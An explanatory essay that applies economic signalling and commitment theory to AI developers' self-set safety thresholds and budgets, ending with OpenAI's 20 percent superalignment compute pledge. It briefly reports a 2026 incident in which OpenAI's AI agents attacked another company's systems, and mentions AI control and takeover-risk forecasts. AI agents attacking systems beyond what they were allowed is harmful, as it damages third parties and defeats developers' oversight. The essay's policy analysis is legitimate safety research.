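# Credibility of Internal Safety Budgets and Risk Thresholds Set by AI Developers

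## What developers set for themselves and why its credibility is in question

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves how much to spend on making those models safe and how much risk to accept when releasing them. They publish some of these decisions and offer them as evidence that they are careful. A few governments have begun to require publication, but the companies still decide most of the content.

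Some of the published figures measure effort. In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Others mark a limit, though some of these are figures only in a loose sense. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "High" level of ability in biology and chemistry in words: the model gives a person with only basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company undertakes not to release a model at that level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

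In both cases, the company that the figure is supposed to restrain chose it, measures itself against it and can change it, so there is reason to doubt how much outsiders can learn about risk from such figures.

### The terms

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, most often covering biological weapons assistance, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

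A threshold has an effect only if the developer attaches a consequence to it. Developers usually do this with an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a specific measure before going further if a model reaches the threshold. The measure may be tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) or filters on what users can ask. The strongest measure is a halt. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

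*Risk tolerance* is a different thing, and readers easily confuse it with a threshold. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Risk tolerance is the amount of expected harm, or the chance of a given harm, that the developer is prepared to accept. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected harm for one route of attack as a product:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

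Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some attack, that one in 1,000 succeeds, and that each success causes $50 million in harm. Expected harm is then $50 million a year, and a model that doubles the chance of success adds another $50 million. A risk tolerance would specify whether that increase is acceptable, which a capability threshold does not. A capability threshold also leaves out how the developer releases the model, so two models at the same threshold can carry very different risks. Anterola and colleagues account for release with a multiplier of 1 for access through a public programming interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 when anyone can download the weights and strip out the safeguards.

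Developers have been slow to state how much risk they will tolerate. *Scaling AI Safely*, a Federation of American Scientists assessment from when only Anthropic and OpenAI had full policies of this type, criticized both companies for not declaring their "risk appetite". The federation also pointed to the wording of thresholds such as Anthropic's, whose next level began at a "substantial" increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. Safeguards cost money, so a developer has a reason to interpret such a word in its own favor. The federation still judged the policies better than nothing and worth encouraging.

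*Residual risk* is the risk that the developer judges to remain after its safeguards are in place. OpenAI built its first framework, from December 2023, around a version of this idea. The company would score a model after mitigation, release it only if the score was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower. This score depends on judging both how dangerous the model is without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. The federation could find no empirical studies of how well safeguards work against catastrophic risks.

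The remaining term, *safety budget*, in its narrow sense means the money, staff or computing power a developer gives to safety. A *safety share* is that amount divided by some total, and it means little unless the developer names the total. The term has a wider sense in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems nobody can fully trust. There the budget is how much usefulness a developer sacrifices for safety. A developer making a small sacrifice adds a protective measure and accepts some inconvenience, while one making a large sacrifice declines to train or release a model whose risks it cannot reduce.

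The two senses can produce figures that look alike. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models carries a computing overhead of about 20 percent. The breach was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's own AI agents attacked another company's systems. The overhead is computing power used to watch models at work, whereas the 20 percent promised to research in 2023 was a share of a stockpile of computing power. The two figures therefore shouldn't be added together, and neither should be treated as delivery of the other.

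Redwood Research also cautions that the effect of the wider budget depends on why the developer is spending it. A developer that shares the concerns of the people pressing for safety, or bargains directly with them, will tend to pick the measures that reduce the most risk for the resources used, so a bigger budget improves safety. One that is responding to regulators, the public or ill-informed staff will tend to pick whatever satisfies them with the fewest resources, and could double its budget while leaving the risk about the same.

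### A price with nobody on the other side

Economists call a price *administered* when a firm or an authority sets it by decision, as when a company decides what one of its divisions will charge another for parts. A market price comes out of trade between independent buyers and sellers. Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of what a market price can convey in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), using the example of tin. When a source of supply fails or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the people who know about it act on what they know, and the price rises. Users of tin who have never heard of the cause then begin to economise. A market price reflects what people know because anyone who thinks it is wrong can trade against it, and loses money if mistaken.

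An administered price is set by the firm rather than by market trading. The firm may know a great deal and may base the price honestly on its costs, but it could publish the same price just because it suited the firm. A buyer who sees only the price cannot tell which it did.

The people who would suffer from an attack that a model made easier have no part in setting the developer's safety threshold, and a biologist who thinks the threshold is too lax has no direct way to change it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that under voluntary commitments, laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and interpret the results. The paper adds that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification. That was true at the time, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to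 publish a justification for any material change. This requirement still does not give outsiders the power to object.

The comparison with economics is limited because nobody buys anything at a capability threshold. A market also wouldn't necessarily get the risk right, since an AI company and its customers could agree on a level of danger that falls mainly on other people. The comparison still applies in that no independent counterparty can push the figure up or down, so something else has to tie it to the facts.

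### When a number is informative

A number that a developer sets for itself is informative if it would change with the risk and outsiders could detect the change. It can meet one condition without the other. If a developer privately lowers its risk threshold in response to strong evidence, the number tracks the risk, but outsiders learn nothing from it. A developer might also publish the exact size of its safety team, which anyone could check against staff lists, but keep the team the same size however dangerous its models were.

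In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Nothing about the figure, a round number announced once, shows whether OpenAI based it on how hard it thought the problem was. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power it had secured by that date and how much of it the research then used.

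A developer's assessment against its own threshold can follow the evidence even when the result burdens the developer, as one would hope if the threshold tracks risk. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, the level above High. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding. The designation was the first at that level, and it required the company to put stronger safeguards in place.

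This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because outsiders mostly hear about the thresholds a developer declares crossed. They hear much less about models that came close but that the developer, after some argument over the test results, placed just below the line. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The reviewers are often internal too. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and that its requirements slow its releases. It names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board to review and oversee these decisions.

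A developer can also keep a strict threshold but measure risk too leniently. A Redwood Research essay predicts that this will be the usual failure even under regulation. It argues that AI companies are likely to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of an AI takeover per year, a level no regulator would knowingly permit. If companies are nevertheless judged to be within a legal limit, the likely cause, according to the essay, is an inaccurate risk assessment rather than a lenient limit. Those percentages are one person's forecast, and many researchers would put them far lower. Whatever the true figure, a strict limit restrains developers less when risk is measured leniently.

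### From voluntary policies to partly legal duties

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023 and helped Anthropic write the first one, which Anthropic published that September. The British government asked other developers about similar policies before its AI Safety Summit in November, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework in December.

Risk thresholds became an industry commitment in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", but the commitments left each company to set its own risk tolerance.

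Twelve developers now have a framework, according to the newest count (Zhu, 2026). For *Silent Revision*, Zhu collected every public version he could find up to September 2026. METR counted the same twelve developers in December 2025. The dates below are Zhu's.

| Developer | First version | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 |
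| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 |
| Naver | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| Magic | July 2024 | none |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 |
| G42 | February 2025 | none |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | none |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | none |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | none |

Seven of the twelve published their frameworks within about two weeks of one another, around the Paris summit of February 2025. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six other signatories without a framework, among them Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, while IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents.

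AI developers became subject to new legal duties in 2025 and 2026. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish their own frameworks and comply with them. In the European Union, developers of the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and those that sign the accompanying code of practice must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

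These duties only partly constrain the numbers developers set. The Californian statute requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses but lets the developer choose them. The European code goes a little further, requiring measurable risk tiers, with at least one above any level the model has reached. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026, partly explains why the requirements are modest. The more demanding state bills failed, and the ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had issued fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

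Developers have kept rewriting the documents, and OpenAI announced another overhaul in August 2026. On 30 November, it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One of its reasons was that pausing work on its most capable models in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common standards would spread that burden across its rivals.

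## When a self-set number can carry information

Outsiders who read a developer's threshold report or safety budget face a problem that economists have studied since the 1970s. One party knows something the other needs to know, the two want somewhat different outcomes, and the informed party chooses what to say. Economists can model this without assuming that anyone is dishonest. They use what each party wants to work out which statements would serve the informed party, and from that, how much a sensible listener should believe.

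### What talk alone can convey

A statement is *cheap talk* if making it is equally easy and safe for the speaker whether it is true or false. A developer's announcement that its model is low-risk comes close to this when nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what a listener can learn from such statements. In the paper's model, a sender observes some quantity, such as the level of a risk, and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows the direction of the sender's bias but cannot observe the quantity.

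They found that in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone, the sender never reports the exact value. Instead, the sender splits the possible values into intervals and in effect reveals only which one contains the true value.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the risk, and the developer wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 60 would report 50. A regulator who expected this would add 10 points, so the developer would report 40, and before long the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

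The developer can still credibly report two broad categories: "low" for risks from 0 to 70 and "high" for risks from 70 to 100. The regulator sets restrictions at 35, the middle of the range, if the report is "low", and at 85 if it is "high". A developer with a risk of 60 wants restrictions at 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully reports "low". With a risk of 80 it wants 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully reports "high". It is honest in the second case because it also wants strict rules for a very dangerous model, only slightly less strict than the regulator does.

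The categories can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer. In this example, a gap of 5 points allows three categories and a gap of 1 point allows seven. With a gap of 25 points or more, messages convey no information. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

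Capability thresholds are also broad categories, and the model suggests an innocent explanation: outsiders may only be able to believe coarse reports. But reassuring reports still need to be read with care, because "low" in the example covers everything up to 70. A listener in the model also knows how far the sender's interests diverge from its own, whereas outsiders have to guess this about an AI company, and the divergence probably grows when a release is worth a lot of money.

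*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models where the speaker can withhold facts but not lie and models where the speaker can say anything without penalty. It studies the case in between, where lying is possible but penalized. Published safety claims seem to fit this case. A developer that invents a test result risks exposure by its own staff, but it risks much less by choosing an easy test and reporting the result accurately.

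### A worked example: "below threshold"

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose that before any testing, an outsider puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20 percent. The developer then tests the model and reports that it is "below threshold", a result its tests give for 95 percent of safe models. The outsider's conclusion should depend on how often the tests give the same result for dangerous models.

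In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, and the tests place 760 of the safe ones below the threshold. If the tests also place 10 percent of the dangerous models (20) below it, then 20 of the 780 models reported as below the threshold are dangerous, or about 2.6 percent. If they place 80 percent of the dangerous models (160) below it, the dangerous share is 160 of 920, or about 17 percent.

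| | Strict tests | Lenient tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models reported below threshold | 10% | 80% |
| Safe models reported below threshold | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of high risk after a "below" report | 2.6% | 17.4% |
| Chance of high risk after an "above" report | 81.8% | 50% |

The same two-word report cuts the outsider's estimate by a factor of almost eight with one set of tests and hardly changes it with the other. An outsider who doesn't know which tests the developer used, and thinks the two equally likely, should arrive at an estimate of about 10.6 percent. If the miss rate were 95 percent, the report would carry no information, because dangerous and safe models would get it equally often.

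A developer's track record is little help in telling whether its tests are strict or lenient. Strict tests would put about 78 percent of models below the threshold, and lenient tests about 92 percent. Over ten releases, that is roughly eight "below" reports against nine. Chance could easily produce that difference, so outsiders need evidence about the tests themselves.

The miss rate can also change once something depends on the result. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) draws on the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adapt their decisions to the policy they face. A policymaker who acts on a pattern in past behavior may therefore destroy it. The related idea that a measure degrades once it becomes a target is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy.

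A developer has little reason to distort a test score before the score has consequences. If a score above the threshold would delay a launch, employees gain from choosing easier tasks, putting less effort into drawing out the model's full ability, or treating a borderline result as noise. None of this requires a false statement, and the miss rate could rise from 10 percent towards 80 without any change in the published reports. Managers can similarly meet a target for safety spending by relabeling teams they already have.

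These predictions are based on incentives, and some incentives push the other way. A developer will suffer if it clears a model that then causes visible harm, and its engineers may care about the result for its own sake. But a measure that worked well before it carried consequences may not keep working once it does.

### Signals that cost something

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows one way around the problem of cheap talk. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see education. In the simplest version, education teaches nothing useful. Employers can still learn from a degree if able people find it easier to earn, because then only they will think it worth the effort. Economists call such an action a *costly signal*.

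The same logic applies to AI developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being believed safe is worth 10 to a developer, and that it can let hostile outside experts test its model for a month before release. A careful developer would lose 4, mostly in time. A careless one would lose 15, because the experts would find faults that delayed the launch. Only the careful developer would accept, so outsiders would learn something from its acceptance. If the careless developer would lose only 6, both would accept and outsiders would learn nothing. If the losses were 12 and 15, neither would accept.

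A large safety budget works as a signal of safety only if a careless developer has more to lose by spending the money than a careful one does, for example because the money pays for investigations that could stop its products. The size of the budget alone is not enough, because a million dollars costs both companies the same amount, and a rich careless company may find it easier to spare.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies these ideas to governments, considering how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not overpower them even if AI gave it the means. Besides costly signals, it discusses "foreclosure guarantees," actions that would make it difficult or impossible to do the feared thing later. A developer could do something comparable by giving an outside body the power to block a release. The developer's intentions would then matter less, so outsiders would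 need to know less about its character.

### Promises that are rational to make but not to keep

If-then commitments concern the future, which creates a further difficulty even when a developer makes them sincerely. Kydland and Prescott analyzed this problem in economic policy, using the example of a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build these defenses, people know it will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams.

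Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) calls a policy *consistent* if it is the best choice at each moment, given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. Such a policy can leave everyone worse off than a fixed rule, because people act on what they expect the government to do later. When the time comes, the government treats those actions as settled and ignores how people's expectations of its policy shaped them. For example, once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everybody copy it, but if people expect the government to reason that way, they will invent less.

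None of this requires bad motives. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should lack discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, considered this the surprising part of their work, because complaints about a greedy despot are easy to understand, but the problem they identified can arise even in a society of identical households.

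A small illustration carries the argument over to a developer that promises to pause if its model reaches a threshold:

- The promise earns trust from staff, customers and officials, worth 5 to the developer.
- There is a 25 percent chance that a model reaches the threshold.
- A pause would then cost the developer 8, and breaking the promise would cost it 3 in lost reputation.

At the start, making and keeping the promise is worth 5 − 0.25 × 8 = 3 to the developer, which is better than making no promise. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer already has outsiders' trust. It would then lose 8 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so it breaks it. Outsiders who can work this out never grant the trust, so the developer misses the gain of 3 because it cannot commit itself in advance. The promise becomes believable only if the developer would lose more than 8 by breaking it.

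Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker who wanted exactly what society wanted. An AI company also wants revenue and a lead over its rivals, so it has reasons to break its word that the government in their flood-plain example didn't have.

Kydland and Prescott proposed rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that the US Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal policy rules that took effect only after two years. A developer that can replace its framework by publishing a new version faces no such delay. But AI changes quickly, and a two-year-old threshold may rest on a mistaken idea of where the danger lies. The theory allows rules that respond to events, as if-then commitments do. The problem arises when the party that made the commitment also decides whether its condition has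 been met and can change the promised response.

Some promises to pause may need no outside enforcement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms in a race. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate and sets a safety line. When the firms' capabilities are above that line, they face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms are level with each other, both pause when they are somewhat above the line and race when they are far above it. A firm can even gain by pausing alone, because its rival also has reason to avoid a disaster. Keeping a promise to pause near the line can therefore be in a firm's own interest. A promise to pause far above the line is much less believable, even though the danger is greater there. Real developers, unlike the firms in this model, can also move the line.

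A developer can also make promises that conflict from the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a firm can keep its risk below a ceiling and still finish on time. A pause achieves both only if it begins before the risk exceeds the ceiling, lasts long enough for safety research to make resuming work acceptable, and ends before the firm's lead runs out. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause is too short and the firm would need 17.2 months. If a company with a 12-month lead published both a strict ceiling and an ambitious schedule, it would have to abandon one of them, whatever it intended.

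### A worked example: the safety budget

Budgets raise a different difficulty from thresholds, because even an accurate and fully audited figure may not reveal how large the risk is. A simple model shows this. A developer chooses its safety spending *s* to minimize its total cost:

total cost = s + aDr · exp(−ks)

*D* is the damage a catastrophe would do and *r* is the chance of one if the developer spends nothing. The developer bears only a share *a* of the damage, and other people bear the rest. The number *k* measures how effective spending is: each further unit of spending removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk. Total cost is lowest where one more unit of spending saves exactly one unit of expected damage to the developer:

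1 = kaDr · exp(−ks), so s* = ln(kaDr) / k

If *kaDr* is 1 or less, the developer spends nothing. Otherwise the budget depends on the product of *a*, *D* and *r*, and an outsider who sees only the budget cannot separate them. The invented cases below all use a damage of 1,000.

| Case | Share borne (a) | Risk without spending (r) | Effectiveness (k) | Budget (s*) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
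| Dangerous model, developer bears little | 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 2.3 | 1% |
| Safer model, developer bears everything | 1 | 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| Dangerous model, better safety methods | 0.1 | 10% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Dangerous model, developer bears everything | 1 | 10% | 1 | 4.6 | 0.1% |

The first two developers publish the same budget of about 2.3, although one started with ten times the other's risk and still has ten times as much after spending it. The developer with better safety methods spends about a third less than the first and ends up with half the remaining risk, so a budget can fall while safety improves. An outsider could work backwards from a budget to the original risk, but only with good estimates of the damage, the effectiveness of the spending, and the share of the damage the developer expects to bear. The developer's lawyers and insurers might have an estimate of that share,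 but outsiders rarely see it.

The remaining risk in this model is 1/(kaD), which doesn't depend on the original risk. A developer with a more dangerous AI system spends more until it reaches the same remaining risk. That level depends on how much of the damage falls on the developer. The formula assumes that each unit of spending removes the same proportion of risk. A different assumption would change the formula, but it would still be hard to infer several unknowns from one number.

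### What drives safety spending in formal models

In fuller models of why AI companies spend on safety, several of the causes have little to do with how dangerous a particular AI system is.

One cause is the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers in a race who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everybody. They describe the two uses as follows:

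performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The safety figure is the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding it. *A* and *B* measure the developer's productivity, while α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

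When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. In one example, α and β are both one half, and developers double their compute without changing how they divide it. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 16 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19 percent. Cheaper chips could therefore make AI more or less safe, and nobody has measured θ well enough to say which.

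Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can push the risk of disaster as low as desired, because its rivals drop far behind and it has room to be careful. A small subsidy may do harm by intensifying the race. Subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer reliably improves safety only if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and only if only the winner can cause a disaster. They checked these claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. They also assumed a fixed prize for winning, and a developer that valued faster progress for its own sake might keep racing after its rivals fell behind. For outsiders reading budgets, this means a developer's safety spending can change because a supplier cut its prices or a rival fell behind, even if its concern about risk has not changed.

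Compute spent on safety also has to be taken from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers whether a laboratory should take it from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. The baseline covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Half the compute goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. A regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research gives safety work more time, but delays both better models and the point at which research compute is freed for other uses.

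Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research reduces the accumulated hazard more per unit of lost service depends on what share of the compute can serve customers when the period ends. Customers are the better source if that share is above 63.5 percent, and research is better if it is below. At 95 percent, each unit of lost service would reduce the hazard by 0.084 if the compute came from customers and by 0.062 if it came from research. At 45 percent, taking compute from research would reduce the hazard more, by 0.111 per unit.

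If research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, that threshold rises above 95 percent, which makes research the cheaper source in every case. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That includes free users and internal use, so research's share could still be below 64 percent. The threshold also rises if customers' benefit from extra compute falls off quickly, or if most safety learning happens without dedicated compute.

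In Gan's model, doubling the share of compute spent on safety from 5 to 10 percent raises the rate of safety learning by only about a fifth. The timing of the spending also affects risk, and a published average for the whole period would not show it. The model starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present as an estimate. Spending a constant 14.8 percent of compute on safety, with customers giving up the extra compute, lowers that chance to 57.7 percent. Spending more at the beginning and less later, with the same total loss to customers, lowers it to 51 percent.

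Gan also tests what happens when a regulator must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. This does little harm as long as safety work doesn't also make models more capable. If safety work might do so, a fixed rule can leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would, even at the baseline limit on lost service and with customers able to use the freed compute. What a company counts as "safety" can therefore matter more than uncertainty about how productive the work is. These results help show what a good safety budget would look like, but they all assume that outsiders can observe and enforce the allocation and that the laboratory has no aims of its own. Real safety budgets are open to doubt because those assumptions may not hold.

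Customers can also push a developer to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice and damage the agency's reputation. The businesses bear such losses directly, so they invest in safety and will pay more for a safer model. The supplier gains from safety only through the fees it can charge.

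Competition generally leads the downstream businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. The supplier may invest too little, because its investment benefits every customer but bargaining gives it only part of the gain. It invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges per use. A business's investment rises with the cost of accidents multiplied by the effect of costs on its profits, so again an outsider who sees the investment cannot infer either factor separately.

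For everyday failures, demand from independent buyers gives a developer's safety spending some connection to risk. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A developer could have a large safety budget because its customers want polite and reliable chatbots, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from that figure about how it handles biological weapons.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak minimum standard can make such a supply chain less safe. If the standard applies only to the businesses that adapt a model, the supplier can do less to make the model safe because those businesses must make up the difference. Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect, and Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and their omission of competition and bargaining. Laufer and colleagues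 also found that suitable standards for both parties can leave both better off. Each can invest without fearing that the other will do less in response, because the standards commit them both in a way that neither could alone.

### Reducing risk or satisfying an audience

The budget example assumed a developer that buys as much risk reduction as it can for its money. That assumption matters because, as Redwood Research cautions, a budget's effect depends on the developer's reasons for spending. The essay also uses "budget" more broadly to include lost speed. A safety measure might set the developer back as much as slowing all of its work by 20 percent.

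The assumption fits what the essay calls a "rushed reasonable developer", a company that agrees with the people worried about risk but has to keep moving, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous for a competitor a year behind to take the lead. This developer benefits from a bigger budget, better safety techniques, and evidence about which risks are real. The essay argues that making it more powerful tends to increase its safety spending, since further capability is then worth less to it, although the effect weakens as advances leak to rivals. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest some caution, because in their model a modest advantage can reduce safety and only a very large one reliably improves it.

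A budget can also apply to a developer that cares much less about these risks. Suppose valuable employees threaten to quit and the company offers concessions up to some total cost. If the employees choose the concessions, they will pick the ones they think reduce risk most. Because they work there, they can also see whether the company delivers.

The assumption fails when the developer is spending to satisfy somebody else. This can include regulators, ill-informed staff, outside assessors who must make their case to a particular audience, or legislators who must specify verifiable measures in advance.

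A variation on the earlier example, also with invented numbers, shows how this changes what a budget means. Suppose a developer would lose 10 if its critics stayed unhappy, and each unit of spending calms them as quickly as it reduced risk in the first case. The developer will again choose a budget of 2.3. But if the measures its critics like are only a tenth as effective against the actual danger, that budget lowers a risk of 10 percent to about 7.9 percent, while the same money spent well would have lowered it to 1 percent. Because the budget depends on the critics' displeasure, it would stay the same if the model were twice as dangerous.

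Redwood Research expects both situations to occur and regards the second as plausibly more important. People who want safer AI can try to strengthen a company's general motivation and then steer it towards useful work, at the risk that the company spends the money on "safety theater" or unrelated problems. Or they can press for particular measures that they have a realistic chance of winning. That chance depends on the cost to the company, but also on how easy the demand is to understand, who happens to support it, and whether anyone can check that the company complied. Redwood leans towards measures that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed. Its example is *AI control*, the study of safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its developers. Outsiders can test these safeguards more reliably than they can test whether a model has good intentions.

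## Safety budgets: what is promised, counted and reported

To judge whether a safety budget is large enough, outsiders need to know what it is a percentage of and which work the developer counts toward it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power left both unclear. These details became important when people familiar with the work said the company had not delivered the promised computing power.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

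OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The team aimed to find, within four years, a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

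"Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI could already use, or also capacity it had ordered for later years. These amounts can differ greatly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion and its contracts for further capacity at roughly $800 billion, with some running to 2036. If Anthropic made the same promise today, 20 percent could mean $1.8 billion or $160 billion.

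OpenAI didn't explain the timing either. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that the team never learned how to calculate the amount. It might have been 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The first reading gives the team four times as much in total as the others. Under the third, a team that got 1 percent in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its promise until the fourth year, which began in July 2026.

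The words "to date" also tied the pledge to a fixed stock of chips, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more. If the total grew fivefold, the pledged 20 percent would fall to 4 percent.

OpenAI also did not promise all of the compute to the new team. It called the team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, and it described the effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The pledge would therefore cover compute that another team used for work on controlling superintelligent systems, but not compute used to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers.

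The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. A few days later Kahn reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

According to these people, OpenAI never set the promised amount aside. The team got its chips from the regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, so the team had to compete with everything else OpenAI wanted to run. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. This fits Kydland and Prescott's argument about promises well, because OpenAI got credit for the pledge when it announced it and afterwards regularly had reasons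 to use the chips elsewhere.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticized it, though Altman said it had never done so and was changing the terms. Leike wrote publicly after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman and Altman returned within days, while one said the team had been short from the start. The sources agreed that the team got far less than 20 percent, but their accounts don't show how much compute other teams spent on the same problem.

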